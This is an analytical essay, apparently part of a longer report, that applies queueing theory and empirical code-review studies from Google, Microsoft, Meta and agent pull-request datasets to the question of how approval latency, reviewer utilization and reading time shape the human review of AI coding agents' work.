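### Why busy reviewers mean long waits

If a change arrived exactly every 20 minutes and took exactly 15 minutes to read, no change would wait, even though the reviewer would be busy 75% of the time. Changes wait because arrivals and reading times are irregular. Three changes may arrive within five minutes and then none for an hour. The three have to be read one after another, and the reviewer can't use idle time afterwards to get ahead on later changes. A reviewer with plenty of free time soon clears the backlog, but one with almost none is still working through it when the next batch arrives.

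The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, from the early 1930s, gives the average wait when changes arrive at random and one reviewer takes them in order:

queue wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × mean review time

Here ρ is utilization, and c is the standard deviation of review times divided by their mean. The congestion factor, ρ / (1 − ρ), is 1 when the reviewer is busy half the time and 15 at 93.75%. The variability factor, (1 + c²) / 2, equals 1 if the standard deviation is as large as the mean. With that variability, 15-minute reviews and a wage of $100 an hour, the formula gives:

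| Utilization | Changes per 8-hour day | Queue wait | Time to verdict | Labor per change, with paid idle time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 | 15 min | 30 min | $50.00 |
| 75% | 24 | 45 min | 1 h | $33.33 |
| 87.5% | 28 | 1 h 45 min | 2 h | $28.57 |
| 93.75% | 30 | 3 h 45 min | 4 h | $26.67 |
| 96.875% | 31 | 7 h 45 min | 8 h | $25.81 |

The reviewer reads each change for an average of 15 minutes in every row. Only the wait differs, and it grows quickly near the bottom because each row halves the reviewer's free time, which doubles the time to a verdict.

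Little's law helps explain the wait of 3 hours 45 minutes. The average number of changes in the system equals the arrival rate times the average time each one stays. At 93.75% utilization, 3.75 changes arrive per hour and each stays for an average of 4 hours, so a new change has an average of 15 others ahead of it. Reviewing those at 15 minutes each takes 3 hours 45 minutes. At 50% utilization, a new change has an average of only one other ahead of it.

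Greater variability in review times lengthens the wait without raising the labor cost. Suppose nine changes in ten take 5 minutes to read and the tenth takes 105 minutes. The mean is still 15 minutes, but the variability factor is now 2.5, and the wait at 93.75% utilization grows to more than nine hours, with most of the queue made up of small changes waiting behind a large one.

### Paying for idle time

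The $25 labor cost used so far covers only the time spent reading a change. A company that employs someone only to review also pays for the reviewer's idle time between changes. At 50% utilization, the reviewer reads two changes an hour, so each review costs $50, compared with about $27 at 93.75% utilization.

The half-idle reviewer therefore costs $23.33 more per change but delivers the verdict three and a half hours sooner, which works out to about $6.70 per hour saved. If an hour of delay costs the company more than that per change, the half-idle reviewer is the cheaper choice. If a developer on the same pay sits waiting, each hour of delay costs $100, far more than the break-even price.

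These are only two of the possible levels of utilization. Begeman puts the right amount of capacity at the point where the cost of more of it equals the cost of delay. In this example, total cost per change is lowest at:

best utilization = 1 / (1 + √(d / w))

where d is the cost of an hour's delay to one change and w is the reviewer's hourly wage. If d is $100, the reviewer should be busy half the time. At $25 the answer is 67%, and at $1 it is 91%. A company that keeps its reviewer 93.75% busy is acting as if an hour of delay cost 44 cents.

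Few companies would say that their delays are that cheap, yet their reviewers get this busy, perhaps partly because the people who fill the queue don't bear the burden. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) describes reviewers' time and expertise as a finite shared resource, and points out that a developer who submits unchecked AI code saves time and leaves the checking to someone else. Each extra change also makes every change behind it wait 15 minutes longer, until the reviewer next runs out of work. This adds about 60 hours of delay in total at 93.75% utilization, but half an hour at 50%.

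The break-even price of $6.70 depends on the reviewer doing nothing useful in the gaps. If the reviewer is half as productive in the gaps as in ordinary working time, the extra cost of slack halves and the break-even price falls to about $3.30. Google's warning about interrupted work is a reason not to assume that the reviewer is fully productive in the gaps.

The calculation also assumes a steady average rate of arrivals. The wait is longer if agents work in batches or all submit at the end of a run. A common approximation replaces the 1 in the variability factor with a measure of how irregular the arrivals are, and if that measure is 4, the wait is 2.5 times as long. The results are long-run averages, and a queue at 93.75% utilization takes weeks to settle at its average, so a busy fortnight may not show the full delay. Reviewing urgent changes first shortens their wait but lengthens the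 wait for the rest. Changing the order lowers the average wait only if the reviewer favors short reviews.

When an approval has a deadline, the average time to a verdict can also hide how many requests miss it. *SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, gives the example of a purchasing agent whose orders of €50,000 or more wait up to ten minutes for a manager and are denied if nobody answers. If each decision takes the manager two minutes on average, the average time to a verdict reaches ten minutes at 80% utilization. More than a third of orders would then miss the deadline, compared with about 8% at 50% utilization. These estimates don't account for denied orders leaving the queue and shortening it. The framework therefore ties the rule for asking a person to the number of people available to answer.

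### Several reviewers sharing a queue

Most companies have more than one reviewer. If each reviewer has a separate queue, the figures above still apply, and one reviewer may sit idle while a colleague has ten changes waiting. A shared queue prevents this. Mathijsen (2017), in *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems*, gives the formula for s reviewers, again with a variability factor of 1:

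queue wait = probability that all reviewers are busy × mean review time / (s × (1 − ρ))

Two reviewers who are each 93.75% busy return a verdict in about 2 hours instead of 4. Eight equally busy reviewers take 39 minutes, nearly as fast as the single reviewer who is idle half the time. Labor still costs $26.67 per change in both cases. The team of eight has so little delay left to remove that cutting its utilization to 50% saves money only if an hour of delay costs more than about $58.

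Larger teams also need proportionally fewer spare reviewers. *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems* (van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart, 2017) explains the rule that the number of spare servers should grow with the square root of the workload. A workload that would fully occupy 4 reviewers might need 6, each busy 67% of the time, while one that would fully occupy 100 might need 110, each busy 91% of the time.

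Begeman objects that this works for supermarket checkouts, where any cashier can serve any customer, but not for code. The owner of a subsystem might review a change in twenty minutes, while someone new to it takes half a day and catches less. Even a much smaller gap can undo the benefit. If two reviewers share a queue that receives 7.5 changes an hour, and half the changes go to someone who needs 30 minutes instead of 15, the average review takes 22.5 minutes. The pair can then review only 5.3 changes an hour, so the backlog keeps growing.

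Attempts to spread review work more evenly have had mixed results. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) reports that Microsoft cut review times by 14% to 21% by considering how many reviews each candidate already had open. In the paper's own trial, a similar change sent work to less busy reviewers but did not shorten the overall cycle, which suggests that busy reviewers were not the main cause of delay there.

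### Bartolucci and Vivo's model of review and rework

The calculations so far end when the reviewer gives a verdict. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, also include the errors that reviewers miss, which return later as work for the same team.

In their model, tasks arrive at random at a team that can supply C hours of human attention per hour. A task done by hand takes τ_H hours on average. For a task that goes to AI, the AI produces a draft at almost no human cost and a reviewer checks it for r hours. The probability that an error gets through is:

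p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) × e^(−κr)

Here p₀ is the probability with no review, p∞ is the part that no amount of review removes, and κ is the reviewer's skill. Each extra minute of review catches less than the one before. An error that gets through costs the team μ_R hours of rework on average, so an AI task takes up this much human time:

τ_A = r + p(r) × μ_R

Removing review can add to a team's work. Suppose that, without review, 10% of an agent's changes come back and take five hours each to repair, an average of 30 minutes per change. If a 15-minute review reduces the share to 2%, the total is 15 + 6 = 21 minutes. Dropping the review would then add nine minutes of work per change, and the team's queue would grow. The team does save time if someone else has to do the repairs, but Bartolucci and Vivo warn that AI looks artificially cheap when customers or other departments have to deal with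 its errors.

The main result concerns AI that saves time on average but makes the work less predictable. Most AI tasks need only a quick check, while a few come back as long repairs. With λ as the number of tasks arriving per hour, and c_A and c_H as the variability of AI and manual tasks, AI shortens the queue only if:

(1 + c_A²) / (1 + c_H²) < (τ_H / τ_A)² × (1 − λτ_A / C) / (1 − λτ_H / C)

The left side compares how unpredictable the two kinds of work are. The right side is the extra unpredictability that the queue can take without longer waits, and it is larger when AI saves a lot of time or when the manual team is close to overload. If τ_A is below τ_H and the condition fails, people spend less time on the average task but tasks wait longer. Bartolucci and Vivo call this the "variance wedge".

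In their example, a manual task takes an hour, with little variation. An AI task takes half an hour to check, and 15% of AI tasks return for repairs that average over two hours, so the mean human time per AI task is 0.85 hours. If a task arrives every two hours on average, the wait is 33 minutes with manual work and 42 minutes with AI. AI gives the shorter wait only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, a rate that would keep the manual team busy 76% of the time.

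But the wait before anyone starts is only part of the delay. Adding the work itself, including repairs, brings the total to 1.55 hours for manual work and 1.56 for AI. With these numbers, AI never lengthens the total by more than about a minute, and at most loads it shortens it. The wedge exists mathematically, but people waiting for a finished task would notice it only if failures were rarer and took longer to repair.

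### Checking less when the queue is long

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sets out a rule for when there is more review work than reviewers can handle: slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. Overloaded reviewers can also read less. Developers who spoke to the researchers for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) blamed the volume of AI-driven changes for both longer waits and shallow or missed reviews.

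Bartolucci and Vivo show that this can be a rational response. In this part of the model, the reviewer glances at a draft and estimates the probability π that it contains an error. An error that gets through costs K. An hour of review costs θ, which reflects the extra waiting it imposes on everything else in the queue. The reviewer then chooses r to minimize θr + Kπe^(−κr). The solution is to skip any draft for which π is below

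π* = θ / (κK)

and to spend (1/κ) × ln(π / π*) hours on the others. As the queue gets longer, θ rises. The reviewer skips more drafts and spends less time on the rest.

In one of their calculations, risky drafts become more common while the arrival rate stays the same. The threshold rises from about 11% to 33%. A draft with a 30% chance of containing an error would have received about half an hour of review before, and now it gets none. Reviewers become less careful at exactly the time when there is more to catch. (The calculation can have several solutions, and Bartolucci and Vivo use the least congested one.)

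On the shortage view, this explains the drop in reviewers' comments on agents' work, although habit or growing trust could also cause such a drop. It also suggests that a review step can lose most of its value before anyone decides to remove it. If reviewers already skip most drafts, a manager may see little reason to keep the step.

### When AI relieves an overloaded team

A manual team that receives more work than it can do has a queue that grows forever. In the model, AI can stop this if it meets two conditions. An AI task has to take less human time than a manual one, with checking and repairs included (τ_A < τ_H). And the team has to send enough of its tasks to AI, namely a share greater than:

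x_c = (λτ_H − C) / (λ × (τ_H − τ_A))

With the same times as before, a team that receives 10% more work than it can handle has to send at least 61% of its tasks to AI to keep up. A team that receives 20% too much can't keep up even if it sends every task to AI, because it would still need 1.02 hours of attention for each hour available. An AI that drafts in seconds may therefore help very little, because the team's workload depends on how much time people spend on the AI's output.

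*Queue & AI* is a theoretical paper, and Bartolucci and Vivo chose its numbers as illustrations. Benchmark scores and drafting speeds would not be enough to test it. A company would need to record when each task arrived, how long people spent on it, whether it contained an error and which later repairs it caused, for long enough to capture the rare, severe failures on which the result depends. The model also treats the team as one pool of attention, so it cannot show AI relieving junior staff while overloading senior reviewers. Bartolucci and Vivo regard modeling this as one of the most important extensions.

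The closest thing to a test comes from the company that He and colleagues studied, where the load per reviewer doubled. Among changes that received a written comment from a human reviewer, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the surge, 114 hours at its peak and about 73 hours in 2026. The company recovered most of its speed by sending fewer changes through that kind of review, which fits the shortage view well. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, so the expensive repairs in Bartolucci and Vivo's model did not show up. But reversals are a crude measure, because they don't include bugs that developers fix without reversing the change, even when a fix takes two days.

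### Where the other two views still hold

Even if a shortage of reviewers causes the problem, people may be reacting to the delay. Going from 30 changes a day to 31 doubles the time to a verdict from 4 hours to 8 and lowers the labor cost per change by 86 cents, so a manager sees the cost of review fall while hearing complaints about waiting. The blogger apenwarr argues that most of the time anything takes is waiting, and that "you can't overcome latency with brute force". By the formula, apenwarr is only partly right. Paying for idle reviewers cuts the time to a verdict from 4 hours to 30 minutes, but it can't cut it below the 15 minutes of reading.

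The reviewer-hours view is right that spare capacity does not reduce the time it takes to read a change. In a large team with a shared queue, delay nearly disappears until the reviewers are almost fully occupied, so most of the remaining burden is their labor. When more work arrives than the reviewers can handle, waiting longer doesn't help either. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes that institutions cap the time they spend on review in each period and carry unfinished work over to the next, which protects the reviewers but not the people waiting for review. If one reviewer receives 320 changes a day and the company won't let the backlog grow, at least 90% of the changes have to go without a full review.

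Other delays have nothing to do with how busy reviewers are. The one-line change that sat overnight would have waited just as long with a second reviewer in the same office, but a reviewer eight time zones away might have read it within minutes. Weekends cause the same kind of delay. The Chromium browser project's guidelines, quoted in *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022), call for a response within 24 hours but don't count weekends and holidays, so a Monday reply to a change sent on Friday evening is on time. The single agent with a four-hour wait in the earlier example is another case. Its sixteen changes a day keep a full-time reviewer only 50% busy, which accounts for 15 minutes of waiting and leaves three and a half hours unexplained.

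Low priority is harder to separate from scarcity. In the survey reported in *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025), 84% of research software engineers spent no more than five hours a week on review, yet many waited four to seven days for a first response. Five hours is an eighth of a working week, and at that utilization the formula predicts a wait of about two minutes for 15-minute reviews. Begeman would answer that utilization should count only the time reviewers have left after their own work. If they set aside an hour a day for review and fill 93.75% of it, the formula predicts that a review will take four hours of that time, or four working days, which is about what the survey found. In that case, though, reviewers are scarce because someone decided to give review only an hour a day, and a second hour would shorten the wait without hiring anyone.

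## How much of code review is waiting and how much is reading

In the running example, a change waits almost four hours for a reviewer who needs 15 minutes to read it. Code review has the best records of any approval gate, so it is the place to check whether those proportions are realistic. The total delay is easy to measure because any code review tool records when a change arrived and when somebody approved it. Reading time is harder to measure because a company has to log what reviewers do on the page, and few companies have published such logs.

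### Google, Microsoft and Meta before agents

Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, analyzed about 9 million changes that Google's developers reviewed between January 2014 and July 2016. The median review took under 4 hours from start to finish. Developers typically waited less than an hour for a first response to a small change and about 5 hours for a very large one. For comparison, the paper cites median times to approval of 17.5 hours at AMD, 15.7 hours for Chrome OS and between 14.7 and 24 hours at Microsoft. Sadowski and colleagues think Google was faster because it expected quick answers, kept changes small (the median was 24 lines) and usually asked for only one reviewer.

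The study measured reading by logging what developers did in the review tool, such as opening a change, viewing the edits or writing a comment. It counted a series of actions on one change as a single session if no more than 10 minutes passed between one action and the next. Over five weeks in late 2016, developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week in these sessions, with a median of 2.6 hours.

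The median developer reviewed 4 changes a week, so 2.6 hours a week works out to 39 minutes per change. Using averages instead, about 25,000 developers at 3.2 hours each spent 80,000 hours a week on some 100,000 changes, or 48 minutes per change. Both figures are rough, because dividing one median by another does not give the median time per change, and the hours include people who looked at a change without approving it. Still, they suggest that reading took up about a sixth of the 4 hours at Google, and probably a smaller share at companies where approval took longer.

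Reviewing code takes a modest part of a developer's week. Developers at Google average 3.2 hours, which is 8% of a 40-hour week. *ReviewRanker* (2023) cites research that found about four hours for developers at Microsoft and five in open source. Monperrus gives a range of 10% to 15% for large organizations, so Google is below that range and Microsoft is near the bottom of it.

Experiments with reminders are another way to separate waiting from reading, since a reminder can get someone to open a change sooner but leaves them just as much to read. *Nudge* (Maddila, Upadrasta and colleagues, 2020) describes a service built at Microsoft that predicts how long a pull request should take and, once it is overdue, messages whoever is holding it up. In a trial on 147 code repositories, the service found 12,356 overdue pull requests and sent messages about a random 8,500 of them. The messages cut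 the average lifetime of a pull request by 61%. The blog post *Build your own “intelligent” code review reminder* gives the drop as 197 hours to 78.

The reminders eliminated about 120 of the 197 hours. Those hours can't have been spent reading, because even if the reminders made reviewers skim, that would have saved perhaps an hour per pull request. The proportion doesn't carry over to code review in general, because the trial covered only pull requests that were already late and some of the wait was for authors to respond to comments.

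Meta ran a similar service and measured its effect on all changes, including those that were never late. Average Time In Review fell by 7%, and the share of changes waiting more than three days fell by 12%. The median at Meta was already only a few hours, but the slowest quarter of changes could take up to a day. Engineers were more dissatisfied with review when those slow reviews took longer.

A later trial at Meta measured both waiting time and reviewer time. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* reports that Time In Review fell by 11.6% when the company named one person as the reviewer instead of leaving a change to a whole team. People still reviewed the changes, and the time they spent on the page did not change significantly.

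### Reviewers of agents' pull requests over seven months

Yu and colleagues found their 400 repeat reviewers in AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that coding agents submitted to GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. Each person had reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, and together they wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months. The study compares the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, so a change in who was reviewing could not have produced the result.

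As median latency rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%. The rise in approvals is steeper when the reviews are sorted into tenths by the reviewer's experience, from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. Requests for changes fell by half across the same tenths, from 11.2% to 5.6%. Along with the 22% fall in comments, the average amount of comment text per review fell from 18.6 words to 13.5.

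Approvals of the agents' pull requests rose with a reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the calendar date. Smaller pull requests do not explain the rise, since the median size stayed flat. Reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general either, since the approval rate for pull requests written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for what remains: reviewers may have reasonably learned to trust the agents, they may have deliberated under a growing backlog and eventually approved the changes, or they may have approved out of habit. Yu and colleagues favor habit, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to have the largest drop in comments (the correlation is −0.56). If reviewers comment less yet take three times as long to respond, the most likely reason is that changes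 wait longer in the queue and get less attention once opened.

The split between waiting and reading is an inference, because nobody observed active review time. The latency figure runs from when the pull request is opened to when the review is submitted, with no record of when the reviewer began to read. When someone reviews the same pull request again, the figure also includes the first round and the agent's revisions.

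The claim that queues grew longer seems safe, because an extra 9.6 hours per review is far too much to be reading time when the pull requests had not grown. The claim that reviewers read less is weaker. A reviewer who finds fewer faults writes fewer comments, even after reading every line. Requests for changes usually come with comments too, so halving the requests would by itself lower the comment count. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether the agents' code was improving.

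Whoever is right, reading makes up a smaller share of the latency in the later half. Suppose reading took 15 minutes in the earlier half, or 6% of the latency. If reading time then fell by 22% along with the comments, it made up 1.4% of the latency in the later half. If reviewers instead became twice as careful and read for 30 minutes, it made up 3.7%.

Another study of open-source projects, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), also finds that merge times are getting longer for both people's and agents' pull requests. Agents' pull requests still merge several times faster than people's, and reviewers discuss them less, even per line of code. The paper also points out that these reviews are hard to count, because often the only person involved is the one who set the agent to work. That person is an independent reviewer if the agent is considered the author, but an author checking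 their own work if the agent is considered a tool.

Many agent pull requests get no review. In the data behind *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, 80% of the merged pull requests with no review or comment were merged within six minutes of being created. These have almost no approval latency and probably took almost no reviewer time, so including them in an average can make human review look much faster than it is.

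### A company whose pull requests tripled

Open-source reviewers are often volunteers who can ignore a pull request for a week, but He and colleagues studied a company that pays its reviewers and sells customer-support software to other businesses. They had records of 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months, using AI tools with no budget limit. The company reached that goal in the tenth month.

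| | Before the surge | At the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

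The doubled load per reviewer counts every pull request, including those no person reviewed. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests, but the share that people reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, so they reviewed about 2.4 times as many as before, or 1.6 times as many per reviewer. Most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, while their approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

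At Google's 39 minutes per change, reading every pull request would have taken the average developer 3.2 hours a week before the surge and 6.6 hours in April 2026, a sixth of a 40-hour week. At $100 an hour, 6.6 hours a week comes to about $2,900 per developer per month, while the company was spending $856 on Claude Code, its main AI coding tool. The Claude Code spending works out to about $19 per pull request, well above the prices per change in Herbold's model, but it covers everything developers used the tool for. The typical pull request had also nearly doubled in size, so 39 minutes may be too little.

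Meta has had a similar surge in code. Adams and colleagues report that changes per developer rose by 51% in a year and lines per change by 106%, so each developer was submitting roughly three times as much code. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

He and colleagues also compared pull requests that the company labeled as AI-authored with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The supplement to the paper divides the time from first commit (the first saved piece of the change) to merge into three phases. These are the differences after June 2025:

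| Phase | From | To | AI-authored pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | first commit | opening of the pull request | 3% shorter |
| Pickup | opening | first human review or comment | 15% longer |
| Review lead | first human review or comment | merge or close | 20% longer |
| Whole cycle | first commit | merge or close | 22% longer |

The paper gives the differences as logarithms (−0.028, +0.139, +0.181 and +0.202), which the table converts. Because they are proportional differences rather than hours, the figures for the phases don't add up to the figure for the whole cycle. In a single pull request, the whole cycle could not lengthen by a larger proportion than every one of its phases. The average increase for the whole cycle can still be larger than the average for every phase, because different pull requests may be slow in different phases.

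He and colleagues conclude that the extra delay falls mainly in the review lead, but this depends on how long each phase lasts. If pickup takes 10 hours and the review lead takes 3, AI authorship adds an hour and a half to pickup and 36 minutes to the review lead. More rework by the author does not seem to be the cause, because the number of review rounds did not differ. Reviewers did write about 9% more comments on the AI-authored changes. Those changes could also be more difficult in ways that their size does not capture.

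### How the company kept pace

At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of the company's pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge, but by early 2026 pull requests were moving quickly again. He and colleagues explain that the company kept pace "by routing work around substantive human review", where substantive review means review with a written comment. Such reviews stayed slower than before the surge, but fewer changes went through them. The share of merged pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell to about 21%, from a peak of about 48% before the goal was set. Others were merged with a silent approval, or with an AI review and automatic approval.

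A shift of this kind can lower the average time substantially even if nobody reviews faster, so a manager who follows only the average would wrongly think that review had sped up. Suppose changes with a full review take 20 hours and all others take 5. If the share getting a full review falls from 48% to 21%, the average falls by a third, from 12.2 hours to 8.2.

Each change that skipped human review saved the company both the wait and the reading, so the company's recovery doesn't show which of the two it was trying to save. The changes that still got a full review are more informative. The company could have sped these up by adding reviewers, but their wait stayed longer than it had been. That looks more like a company short of reviewer hours than one that would do anything to avoid delay, although it may simply have found the automated route easier.

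The quality measures did not get worse. The share of reversals stayed flat, and He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair AI-authored changes more often. In the week after such a change, its author was more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository, but also more likely to open a new feature. The two effects differed by 0.3 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero, so developers were busier but did not spend a larger part of their time on fixes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. These measures would not detect code that slowly becomes harder to maintain, or a fault that nobody has noticed yet.

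### The ratio of waiting to reading

Among these sources, only Google's data can be used to estimate reading time per change, which comes to 39 minutes. The table applies that estimate to the other latencies, alongside the running example's 15 minutes.

| Changes | Median latency | Reading share if reading takes 15 min | Reading share if it takes 39 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2014–2016 | under 4 h | over 6% | over 16% |
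| Three Microsoft projects | 14.7 to 19.8 h | 1.3% to 1.7% | 3.3% to 4.4% |
| AMD | 17.5 h | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| Agents' pull requests, earlier half of reviews | 3.9 h | 6% | 17% |
| Agents' pull requests, later half of reviews | 13.5 h | 1.9% | 5% |
| Merged agent pull requests with a review or comment | 2.2 h | 11% | 30% |

On these assumptions, each hour of reading comes with between 2 and 80 hours of other time, and at least 5 in most rows. The range is wide partly because the studies start and stop timing at different events. The other time includes queue wait, but also revisions by the change's author and the nights and weekends when a reviewer could not reasonably have answered. At Google, over 80% of changes needed at most one round of revisions, so revisions probably don't account for most of the other time there.

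It is therefore plausible that reading takes up 6% of the approval latency, as in the running example, though the example may understate how long reviewers take to start. In the later half of Yu and colleagues' data, reviewers who read twice as fast would shorten a 13.5-hour delay by at most 20 minutes, while opening every change immediately would remove most of the delay.

Pull request size also suggests that waiting and reading behave differently. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) measures effort by the number of reviews and comments, and finds that this number tracks the size of a pull request more closely than time to merge did in earlier research. The paper therefore treats effort and latency separately.

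### Why timestamps do not give reviewer hours

Code review tools normally don't record when someone starts reading. If a reviewer studies a change for half an hour and approves it without comment, the tool records only the approval. He and colleagues count all of that reading as pickup, because pickup lasts until the first human review. The review lead then runs from the approval to the merge and includes none of that reviewer's reading. Reviewers approved about half of the company's pull requests without comment, so part of the 20% longer review lead may be time that approved changes spent waiting for someone to merge them.

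The recorded start of the wait is also unreliable. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of coding agents at a financial technology startup, warns that a pull request is not always ready for review when it is opened, so the time to first approval can include time spent writing the code. GitHub's coding agent opens a draft pull request before it begins work, so a half-hour task would show half an hour of "waiting for review" before there was anything to review. The researchers asked the startup's two engineers whether they read every changed line, because the records could not show this.

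Even a perfect count of reviews doesn't show how many hours they took. At the company in He and colleagues' study, if a review with a written comment takes 30 minutes and a silent approval takes one minute, the time each reviewer spent on review rose by about 15% over the surge. If a silent approval takes 15 minutes, it rose by nearly 50%. The timestamps could be the same in both cases. In the first case, reviewers had hardly any extra work and the checks had become a formality, while in the second the company was using much more of its developers' time.

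Multiplying latency by a wage is even worse. At $100 an hour, the rise from 3.9 to 13.5 hours would count as an extra $960 per review, even though reviewers may have been spending less time on each one.

Companies can measure review time more accurately by logging activity, as Google did with its review sessions and Meta with Eyeball Time, but these logs also involve guesses. Google's 10-minute rule ends the session if a reviewer thinks about one function for 12 minutes without touching the mouse, and it counts a nine-minute coffee break as review time.

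Eye tracking measures reading more directly. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked practitioners' gaze as they reviewed code. They spent longer looking at code labeled as written by a language model, and some said they had been more careful with it. But their eyes moved in steps of about the same length across labeled and unlabeled code, which the researchers interpret as equal thoroughness. The longer reviews would have cost an employer more in wages, apparently without a closer check of the code.

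## Whether parallel work makes delay harmless

In the code review data, changes wait far longer than anyone spends reading them. This supports the view that review gets removed because of delay, but only if the waiting does harm. People who blame reviewer hours instead argue that the waiting is mostly harmless, because the agent can do other work in the meantime.

### How other tasks fill the wait

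Computer processors already work this way. Fetching a value from main memory can take hundreds of clock cycles, long enough for hundreds of simple calculations. Many processors therefore keep several threads (separate streams of instructions) ready and switch to another when one has to wait. This technique, called latency hiding, doesn't make the memory any faster, but the processor spends little time idle.

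An agent slot, meaning the capacity to run one agent at a time, can treat tasks like threads. Suppose each task takes w hours of agent work and then waits d hours for a verdict. The slot stays busy if the other tasks last until the first verdict arrives, which requires:

tasks in rotation ≥ (w + d) / w

In the running example, keeping one agent busy takes (0.5 + 4) / 0.5 = 9 tasks. With three tasks in rotation, the agent's slot is busy a third of the time, and with one, 11% of the time. The calculation uses the fan-out formula from robotics with the roles reversed, since it counts the tasks that keep one agent busy.

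The number of tasks an agent needs in rotation depends heavily on the delay. An agent that works through the night needs 31 if it submits a change at six in the evening and gets a verdict at nine the next morning.

### More unfinished work and more reading

Little's law gives the same answer. An agent that finishes two changes an hour, each of which takes 4.5 hours from start to verdict, has 2 × 4.5 = 9 unfinished changes on average. If the delay grows and the agent keeps working at the same pace, the number of unfinished changes grows too.

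The table shows an agent that runs around the clock, assuming that reviewers are available at all hours and take 15 minutes per change.

| Approval latency | Tasks in rotation to stay busy | Reading per day, one task at a time | Reading per day, full rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 h | 3 | 4 h | 12 h |
| 4 h | 9 | 1 h 20 min | 12 h |
| 13.5 h | 28 | 26 min | 12 h |
| 24 h | 49 | 15 min | 12 h |

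Each change costs $25 to read in every case. With a 4-hour delay, filling the rotation with nine tasks raises the daily cost of reading ninefold, from about $133 to $1,200. The longer the delay a company hides with parallel work, the more reading it adds for its reviewers, because the agent's idle time had limited how many changes there were to read.

The comparison with memory also fails here because a memory system can work on many requests at once, while a reviewer reads one change at a time. Once changes arrive faster than reviewers can read them, extra tasks in rotation only make the queue longer. Even below that rate, going from 30 changes a day to 31 doubles the time to a verdict and raises the number of unfinished tasks from about 17 to 33, for 3% more output.

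Delay is harmless only if the tasks are independent, there are enough of them worth doing, idle sessions cost almost nothing, and people can switch between tasks with little lost time or effort.

### Which agents can work while they wait

While a result awaits approval, an agent can't work on tasks that depend on it. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to surveying how many agents avoid such waits. In interviews with the teams behind 20 agent systems, it found that 15 could operate asynchronously, some processing requests in hourly or overnight batches. The other five, including voice agents, needed to respond in real time.

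Pan and colleagues also surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in production or in a pilot. Of the 53 who answered the question about response time, 66% could accept minutes or longer, and 17% had set no explicit limit. The respondents came largely from the researchers' networks and from events about agents, and they answered in 2025.

These results concern how long people will wait for an agent, not how long its finished work can wait for a person. A hospital may accept a 10-minute wait for an agent to prepare an insurance request, but not a 4-hour wait for a clinician to sign it. The interviewed teams tolerated waits of minutes because the agents were about ten times faster than people. If an agent does a 100-minute job in 10 minutes, it saves time only if approval arrives within 90 minutes. With a 4-hour wait, doing the job by hand would have been faster, unless the manual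 work also had a queue, as it may where staff are short.

The survey also found that 68% of the agents carry out at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Frequent stops make it harder to fill the waiting time with other tasks. An agent that works for five minutes and then waits four hours needs 49 tasks in rotation to stay busy.

### Enough tasks worth doing

If an agent has N independent tasks that each take w hours of work, and each verdict arrives d hours after the work is submitted, an agent that keeps working receives its last verdict after N × w + d hours, provided the reviewers keep up. Only the wait after the last task adds to the total, because the earlier waits overlap with other work.

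| Tasks on the list | Hours with review | Hours without review | Share of the time due to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 89% |
| 10 | 9 | 5 | 44% |
| 100 | 54 | 50 | 7% |

A team with ten things to do would therefore still notice the delay. Somebody has to come up with 80 tasks a week to keep one agent busy for eight hours a day.

Some organizations have a backlog of neglected work. According to *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, a summary of a 2025 study at the company, 8.6% of the tasks that employees gave to Claude were small fixes they had put off. Such fixes help fill a rotation of parallel tasks, but people presumably put them off because they weren't worth much. If a fix is worth $10 and costs $25 to review, the company would do better to leave the agent idle.

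When empty agent slots are visible on a screen, it is easy to feel that they should be filled. Ward (2026), in *The wait-gate has a paid skip*, compares running parallel agents to the game FarmVille, where a player sees an empty plot, feels that it is going to waste and plants something. A manager who judges a team by how busy its agents are may encourage the same habit. Agent utilization would then be high, but reviewers would spend their days on changes that nobody much wanted.

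### What an idle session costs

A coding session that waits for a person usually costs very little, because AI companies charge mainly for the tokens a model processes, and their hardware can serve other customers in the meantime. By contrast, a drone burns fuel while it waits for its operator, and a contractor who waits for instructions still charges for the time. Resuming a coding session may cost somewhat more after a long wait if the model has to process the earlier conversation again.

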